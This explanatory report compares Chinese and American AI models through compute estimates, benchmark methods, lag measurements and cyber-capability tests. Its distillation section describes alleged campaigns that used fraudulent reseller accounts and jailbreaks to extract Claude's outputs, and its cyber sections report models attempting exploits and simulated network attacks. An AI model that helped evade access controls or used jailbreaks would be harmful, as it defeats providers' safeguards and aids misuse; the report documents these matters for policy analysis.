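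Many readers, including some of the investors who sold technology shares in January 2025, took DeepSeek's $6 million figure for the cost of building its technology. Patel and colleagues compared this to mistaking the price of one item on a parts list for the price of the whole product. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* presented $6 million and 2,048 chips as the company's claim about R1, although DeepSeek had given both figures for V3.

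Their own estimate of DeepSeek's resources was far larger. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate, and believed it had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Those 20,000 chips could have supplied all the chip-hours reported for V3 in about six days. DeepSeek evidently had room for much other work, though it shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it and also used them for trading.

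These numbers come from analysts' knowledge of the chip trade, and nobody could have derived them from V3's weights. They could also be misread. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* gave the answer as $1.3 billion, which was a figure for total spending on servers. A company can use the same servers for years to train many models and serve its customers, so their full price is not the cost of training V3. The $5.576 million figure covers training V3 but not the rest of DeepSeek's spending. A foreign government needs both numbers, because $5.576 million indicates how cheaply others could copy the result once they know how, while $1.3 billion is closer to what a country must already have before one of its companies can find out how.

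The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1 was simplified in a similar way. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared it with much higher figures for American models. The $294,000 covers only the last three rows of the table, the stages in which DeepSeek taught an existing model to reason, mainly through reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for correct answers). As Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained, it does not include the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. It also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments with its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

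The R1 figure is harder for outsiders to check than the V3 one. In reinforcement learning the model writes many attempts at each problem, so the amount of arithmetic depends on their number and length, and the formula for training on text does not apply. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left the computing figure out of its first R1 paper because it would reveal more chips than the company's public image suggested. The hours DeepSeek later published are only about 5 percent of V3's, which gives the suspicion little support, although a figure for successful runs does not show how much computing the whole project used.

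### Applying the method to Kimi K3

Moonshot's model card gives the number of parameters K3 uses for each token, which was still missing after the launch. K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts per token and uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Before the weights came out, an analyst could have guessed this number from the proportions in other models. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, which would have suggested about 86 billion for K3, while V3's proportions would have suggested about 154 billion. This difference alone would have made any estimate of training compute uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

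K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. The weights do not record how many tokens Moonshot used. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion for K3's predecessor. The same number for K3 would give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the estimate for V3, and 30 trillion would give 1.9 × 10^25. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as for K2, to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in China's draft export rules. K3 probably falls well short of that, but the draft still covers it because of its size.

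This estimate leaves out the later stages of K3's training. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine models, covering three areas of work at three levels of reasoning effort, and then combined their abilities in one. Across training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments where a model can practise tasks. The formula captured nearly all of V3's training, because the final stage took only 0.2 percent of the chip-hours, but it may miss a substantial part of K3's.

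Moonshot also says that K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, measured by how much a model improves for a given amount of computing. If so, training K3 with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as using 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP with K2's methods, and a rival who counted only operations would underestimate Moonshot's progress.

Outsiders can test parts of the claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. One component lets each layer draw on the results of much earlier layers instead of only the one before it. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that this component improves efficiency 1.25-fold and adds about 4 percent to the cost of training. Any well-funded university could check this by training two small models, one with the component and one without. The full gain is harder to confirm because it also depends on Moonshot's choice of training data. Neurohive's *Kimi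 K3 Review* notes that the company published its methods for collecting the data but not the data itself.

### What the weights leave out

An observer has to take DeepSeek's account of its training data on trust. The company says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no text generated by other models. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which V3 may have learned from indirectly. Patel and colleagues believe some of the data came from OpenAI's models, which would make part of V3's ability the product of distillation. The weights are a compressed result of the training data, and a tester cannot unpack them into a list of documents to see who is right.

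Outsiders also can't tell from the model how many chips the developer has, because a few chips running for a long time can do the same work as many running briefly. At the speed implied for V3, the lower estimate for K3 is about 8.2 million chip-hours. Moonshot could have used 2,048 chips for five and a half months or 10,000 chips for five weeks, and the finished model would look the same. The difference is large for a rival, because a company with 10,000 chips can train several such models in the time a company with 2,048 needs to train one.

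The final weights don't show failed experiments either. DeepSeek discusses some unsuccessful attempts in the R1 paper, but its cost table has no row for them. Patel and colleagues say that one of V3's main innovations, a way of using less memory for earlier text, took a team several months to develop. A country that downloads V3 gets the innovation without the months of work, but learns little about how many other ideas DeepSeek tried and dropped.

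Company accounts are a better source for this kind of spending. Epoch AI compares developers' total spending on research computing with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, it takes the spending from published financial figures and matches each period with models released about three months later, because research spending comes before release. The method works only for companies that disclose their finances, and even then the match between a year's spending and a group of models is approximate.

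The number of people a country could serve with its best model depends on how fast the model runs and how many chips are available to run it. Anyone with K3's weights and a suitable group of chips can measure the speed. Estimates of how many chips China has, and what share companies can spare from training, have to come from customs records, corporate filings and intelligence.

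## How testers turn a model into months behind

A government that tests a foreign model gets a list of percentage scores, which seldom all favor the same model. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. The model beat Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 by 93 percent to 82 on one set of contest mathematics problems but lost to it by 47 percent to 40 on one set of hacking exercises. CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking lagged behind the leading American models but did not say by how many months.

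In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in May, CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months. Other testers' estimates for Chinese or open-weight models in 2026 go as low as two months. The estimates differ mostly because the testers count different things.

### Nine benchmarks and one score

CAISI ran V4-Pro on rented cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check for configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one test, GPQA-Diamond. It used nine benchmarks, two of them held-out, in five fields. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by V4-Pro and by two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

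| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real programs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language), held-out | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
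| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private, held-out | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. In CAISI's version every model has a capability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and

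chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that V4-Pro was not tested on. It weighted the five fields equally, and weighted the benchmarks equally within each field. Unlike a plain average, this method can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks, provided the sets overlap enough.

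The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in capability is left. CAISI reports capability in points, like chess ratings, and every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4-Pro, which gives

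ratio of odds = 3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 percent of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4-Pro's odds are 9 ÷ 12.5, or 0.72 to 1, so it would solve the task 42 percent of the time. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4-Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time. "Triples" is a rounded figure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which would make the ratio 14 instead of 12.5 and lower V4-Pro's success rate on the first task from 42 percent to 39.

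The averages in the table differ by less than this example suggests, because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does. The formula also assigns each model a single capability value for all kinds of work. V4-Pro matched GPT-5.5 on PUMaC but was far behind on hacking puzzles, so the 42 percent is too low for mathematics and probably too high for hacking.

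### From a score to a date

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date, then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The GLM-5.2 report explains that the lines start at the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason step by step.

Analysts measure the lag as the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier date when American models reached the same score. CAISI found that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. The two countries' frontiers on the chart are also roughly eight months apart.

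CAISI gives V4-Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months up to GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. At that rate, the margin equals only about two weeks of progress. But it covers only the statistical noise in these tests, not the possibility that other tests would have produced a different result.

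The number of months also depends on how fast the leader improves. A gap of 460 points would equal about four months if the American frontier had risen twice as fast. A follower can therefore fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stays the same.

### Why DeepSeek's own tests implied two months

By DeepSeek's figures, V4-Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for around two months. CAISI attributed the difference between this estimate and its own to the choice of benchmarks. V4-Pro did worse on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which DeepSeek's technical report did not feature. CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4-Pro did badly.

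CAISI reran one of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported and got the same result, and nothing here suggests that DeepSeek invented its scores. On the other six benchmarks in CAISI's table, V4-Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five points of it, so someone who saw only those six would also have judged the two models about equal.

One likely reason for the pattern is training on public tests or similar material, which held-out tests guard against. Another is that some public tests have become too easy to separate the leading models, as happens when they all score above 90 percent. Test secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because V4-Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

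Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When CAISI tested the model on PortBench, it solved 42 percent of the tasks, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8 and 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running the models itself.

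### Objections to the eight months

Brand and Lambert (2026) argued in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the same three benchmarks account for the large difference in scores, and they criticized each one. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4-Pro and estimated the rest. PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

CAISI gives five fields equal weight. Among the nine benchmarks that V4-Pro took, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond each count for a fifth because each is the only test in its field, and PortBench counts for a tenth. These three tests carry half of the weight, while the mathematics tests do little to separate the models. A suite with more coding and less abstract reasoning would probably have given a shorter lag. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have chosen them by their results, but that doesn't show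 that five equally weighted fields are the right summary of a country's AI.

The individual complaints are weaker. CAISI scored every model the same way on ARC-AGI-2, so the method is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between V4-Pro and Opus 4.6. The secrecy of PortBench is a drawback, because other countries have to take an American agency's word for the result, but publishing the tasks would defeat their purpose. V4-Pro also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, which lends the result some support because a private foundation keeps those questions.

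Brand and Lambert's more serious objection concerns how CAISI ran the coding tasks. It gave every model the same simple setup, a command line in a loop with a fixed budget of tokens. Developers train their models to work inside much more elaborate programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, where the models can perform better. Small changes to the setup can affect scores a good deal. In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics problems, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Better setups would presumably raise the American scores too, and nobody has shown which side would gain more. Brand and Lambert disagree about the true gap, with Lambert thinking it is larger.

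CAISI's cost comparison has a different weakness, in that it leaves out the American models that a cheap Chinese model undercuts most. In choosing an American model to compare with V4-Pro, CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above.

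UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) instead chose its reference model by ability, comparing V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking skills. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Both comparisons use advertised prices rather than measured running costs. Together they suggest that V4-Pro was far cheaper than a large American model of similar ability in one field, but only somewhat cheaper than a small American model built to be cheap.

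### A lag that grows every day

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked back from the day the weights appeared to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On December 3 the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed:

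lag today = lag at release + days since release = 64 + 29 = 93

The lag grows by one day every day that K3.1 Pro remains the best open-weight model, and falls only when someone releases a better one. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, about 100 days before those of K3.1 Pro. If no other open-weight model had passed K3 in between, the lag would have reached about 195 days by November 3, then dropped to 64 the next day with the release of K3.1 Pro. Two newspapers could then have correctly reported figures more than four months apart in the same week. Other strong open models did appear that autumn, so the real peak was probably lower.

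The lag also depends on which release date testers use. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on October 24 and published the weights 11 days later. If customers could use the online service from the first day, China's public lag at that point was 53 days. For anyone who needs the weights, the lag was 64 days.

Neither number measures how far the leader has moved since. On December 3, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, and K3.1 Pro scored 337. If Fable 5.2 had scored 500, K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind, because the lag depends only on when a closed model first reached 337.

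Epoch AI accounts for the lag's daily growth by averaging. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and measured how long before that date the closed frontier had been at a similar level. The average was four months. This describes a typical day in that period better than a lag measured at release, when the lag is smallest.

### What counts as catching up

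Epoch AI's estimate of an average four-month lag depends on a lenient rule. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

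Even with exact scores, testers have to decide which older model to measure the lag from. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. That puts it between GPT-5, from August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind if measured from GPT-5, which it had passed, but five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had yet to match. Raschka's rule measures from the first closed model with at least the same score, as in the five-month figure. CAISI's comparison of V4-Pro with GPT-5 is based on similar ability, which can give a longer lag when the frontier moves in jumps.

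Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of task they can complete. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The report's September edition put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

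By Mozilla's fit, the doubling takes only 3.9 months for open models. At that rate, they would reach the current level of closed models in about three months and, if both trends held, catch up with them within a year. Two fitted lines are limited evidence for that forecast, especially as Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing a gap that widens over time. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Still, Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months is close to Epoch AI's.

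SemiAnalysis instead measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they chose benchmarks in use at the time and ran most of the tests themselves. They found that the time open models took to catch up halved with each generation.

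In their account, an American laboratory starts an era with a new method, and other developers work out what it did and copy it, sometimes using distillation. The measure therefore shows how quickly a new method spreads, not how far open models are from the best closed model today, which may have improved a great deal since the era began. Open developers could copy each breakthrough twice as fast as the last one and still be four months behind on Epoch AI's index.

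### Hacking ability, measured separately

Governments care about hacking skills in particular, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. UK AISI tests models on 70 short tasks, each needing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. An attack on one range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

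On the short tasks, V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even at release. V4-Pro seems to have had many of the separate skills but not the ability to combine them over a long attack. UK AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has more of them. Its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers both kinds of test and is down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute said its setup probably led it to underestimate the open models slightly.

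Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber capabilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) reports that the best open model on this index in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than Epoch AI's general average of four months, so open models appear to be weaker at hacking than their overall scores suggest.

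Kimi K3 showed the sharpest contrast with American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two governments published on July 23, before the weights were out, tested the model on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the exact scores: 32.2 percent for K3, 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, which the testers did not name. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

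On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models in earlier tests had finished it in six and seven.

The comparison with 76.2 percent sets K3 against the very best hacking models rather than American models in general. In the GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 40.7 on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 a score of 38.1, not far above K3's. The two reports are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the later one. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, so a paying customer would have got less help from them. K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone and had a wide margin of error. The testers called the results preliminary and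 gave no lag in months.

K3.1 Pro did much better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares it with Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, so K3.1 Pro was about four months behind when it was introduced and about five when its weights came out. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro finished one of the ranges in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, this difference is not evidence that K3.1 Pro is better at hacking.

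The result may also understate what Moonshot can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before release. If the reduction worked, Moonshot could have built a model better at hacking than the one UK AISI tested.

### Several correct lags at once

GLM-5.2 is the clearest case, because several testers measured it within weeks of its release on June 16, 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, one tester, yaroslavvb (2026), used a general index from Artificial Analysis.

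| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General index, used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks, UK AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Combined cyber score, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| Combined score in all fields, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| Long simulated attacks, UK AISI | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

The model and the release date are the same in every row, so the differences come from the tests and from how testers combine them. Chinese developers evidently trail by different intervals in different areas, so a single lag is not enough. A ministry worried about attacks on its power grid should use a different row from an investor comparing general-purpose assistants.

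The estimates also differ because testers compare different groups of models. CAISI compares countries, using the best publicly released Chinese and American models, open or closed. Raschka, Epoch AI, Mozilla and UK AISI compare open models with closed ones, wherever they come from. The results are similar as long as the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but a strong closed model from China would count only in CAISI's comparison. China is ahead among open models. On December 3, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days more than K3.1 Pro.

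Trends are safest to read within one measure, but even then the tests may have changed. CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind in the spring and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in the summer. Some of China's apparent two-month gain may have come from the new set of tests. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4-Pro's weakest tests, and added ExploitBench. On the tests given to both models, their scores differ by only about two points, except on the hacking puzzles, where GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent and V4-Pro 32 percent.

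## How much of the demonstrated ability is home-grown

Chinese developers train their models partly using American chips and, if American companies and officials are right, partly on answers from American models. A strong release from Moonshot or Z.ai therefore doesn't show how good the next one would be without those chips and answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down, and the current lag doesn't show that.

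They divide the sources of Chinese ability into home-grown and US-derived. The home-grown sources are domestic computing power, talent and data. The US-derived sources are smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), espionage, researchers returning from the United States, and Chinese engineers' use of American models in their work.

Washington could not take away everything in the second group. A researcher who trained in California and now works in Beijing will remain useful there, as will data that a company copied last year. Other inputs, such as chips and the answers of older models, become outdated and need constant renewal. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to stop.

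### The distillation allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

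Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba, covering April 22 to June 5, 2026. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, lists all four campaigns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
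| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | Multi-step tasks, software engineering, long tasks |

The simplest way for a developer to use such exchanges is to train a model to imitate Claude's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and to grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A developer can also prompt Claude to generate tens of thousands of new tasks for training a model.

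Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. An ordinary customer who wanted the best coding tool might also switch that fast, so the accounts and the repetitive prompts are better evidence than the timing.

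Only Anthropic has the full logs, and SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on chips. It argues that much of China's fast progress comes from American models, so observers are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic therefore gains if people believe the allegations, though this doesn't make them false.

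DeepSeek's R1 paper provides a reference point for the number of exchanges. The company used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to teach six smaller models to reason. The exchanges attributed to Moonshot number about four times that, and those attributed to DeepSeek less than a fifth. The comparison is rough, since one long task can take dozens of exchanges. If each of Moonshot's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, a figure assumed for illustration, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.04 percent of the text Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. That is far too little to supply a model's general knowledge, but enough to influence how it plans a task or uses a tool. Anthropic published the accusation five months before Kimi K3 came out, so it is not direct evidence of how Moonshot trained K3.

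According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the US government made its own accusation on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, a day after a House committee advanced a bill on the subject. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed entities "principally based in China" (PBS, 2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI* quotes him describing tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The memorandum may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities.

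By September, federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said such training was not the only explanation for China's progress. In November, Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* reported that an investigation of more than 300 documents had found distillation on an industrial scale.

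The accused companies have only partly answered the charges. DeepSeek said it added no text from other models to V3's base training, but that statement predates Anthropic's accusation and does not cover the later stages of training, where Claude's answers would be most useful. Alibaba has denied an allegation about supplying chips, but SCSP describes that as separate from distillation.

Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. They can do so openly because the Chinese developers published the weights, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what it accuses the Chinese companies of doing. For judging national ability, though, dependence on another country's model matters more than whether its use was permitted. An American product built on Kimi is also poor evidence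 of what its makers could do alone.

### Do distilled models only look good on benchmarks?

Kratsios wrote that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals and only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Kimi K3 seems to fit this description. scaling01 points out that its launch scores, taken at face value, put it level with American models released one to seven weeks earlier, but Raschka's index put it 95 days behind when the weights came out.

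There are good reasons to expect a copied model to do worst on long tasks. A model that imitates another's successful answers sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Small differences in reliability also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original gets each step of a task right 98 percent of the time and the copy 95 percent. On one-step questions they look almost equal. If a task has 32 steps and every one has to succeed, as a simplified version of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, the results are

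original: 0.98^32 ≈ 52 percent; copy: 0.95^32 ≈ 19 percent

DeepSeek V4-Pro fit this pattern. It kept up with recent closed models on short hacking tasks but did much worse on the long attack. But a developer that was short of chips and had copied nothing might get the same results, because training on long tasks takes a lot of computing power. A model may work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

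The best counter-evidence comes from tests that no developer could have trained on. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, ran several models on ten hacking scenarios built from unpublished security flaws that Lebovic's team had found. One of the flaws let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. A model passed only if it found and exploited the flaw. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 both did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model from which critics say Z.ai distilled GLM-5.1.

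Kratsios's description does not fit GLM-5.1, because either the critics are right and a distilled model can beat its source on unfamiliar work, or they are wrong and Z.ai reached that level by other means. The campaign that Anthropic reported is also unlikely to explain the Alibaba result, because it began on April 22, only two days before Lebovic published that result. However, Alibaba could have copied from Claude before the campaign began.

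Lebovic thinks the official view was correct until a few months earlier. The previous large Qwen model had scored well on public benchmarks but badly on the same ten scenarios. Ten scenarios in one field are a small sample. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also beat GLM-5.1.

A model trained on another model's output can surpass it if the developer uses more than the other model's answers. When Claude writes the tasks and a computer checks the results, the new model learns from its own attempts, so Claude's ability does not limit how capable the new model can become. Kimi K3.1 Pro's December results are even harder to reconcile with the memorandum, because the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on long simulated attacks, where a model that only imitated another should have been weakest.

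### Computing power that no released model reveals

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that comparing models missed the larger American advantage in the number and quality of chips. The prediction overestimated Chinese models, which testers still found to be several months behind in 2026. The argument about chips has held up better. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

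Satellite images provide some of the best evidence about Chinese capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. They looked for buildings with dense cooling equipment, because AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their servers. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that the site was running, although one of the four buildings showed no sign of operating.

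They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would fill the three working buildings. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the three buildings. Cottier and Bye estimate that total sales of the 910C had reached 907,000 by the end of March 2026. At their rate of 0.76 H100s per chip, those would equal about 690,000 H100s, or some 60 percent of Colossus 2.

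Going by the Horinger estimate, Chinese hardware seems sufficient for a single training run of K3's size, but it is much less adequate for the experiments before such a run and for serving customers afterwards. At the speed implied for DeepSeek V3, 81,000 H100s could complete the lower estimate of K3's training compute in about four days and reach 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. A real run would take longer, because Huawei's chips probably work together less well than Nvidia's and the site most likely serves many customers.

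Estimates of the gap in computing power between the US and China depend on what analysts count. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at nine to one. The national ratio is presumably smaller because China has other chip makers and also uses Nvidia chips, while Nvidia sells to many countries. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million imported Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

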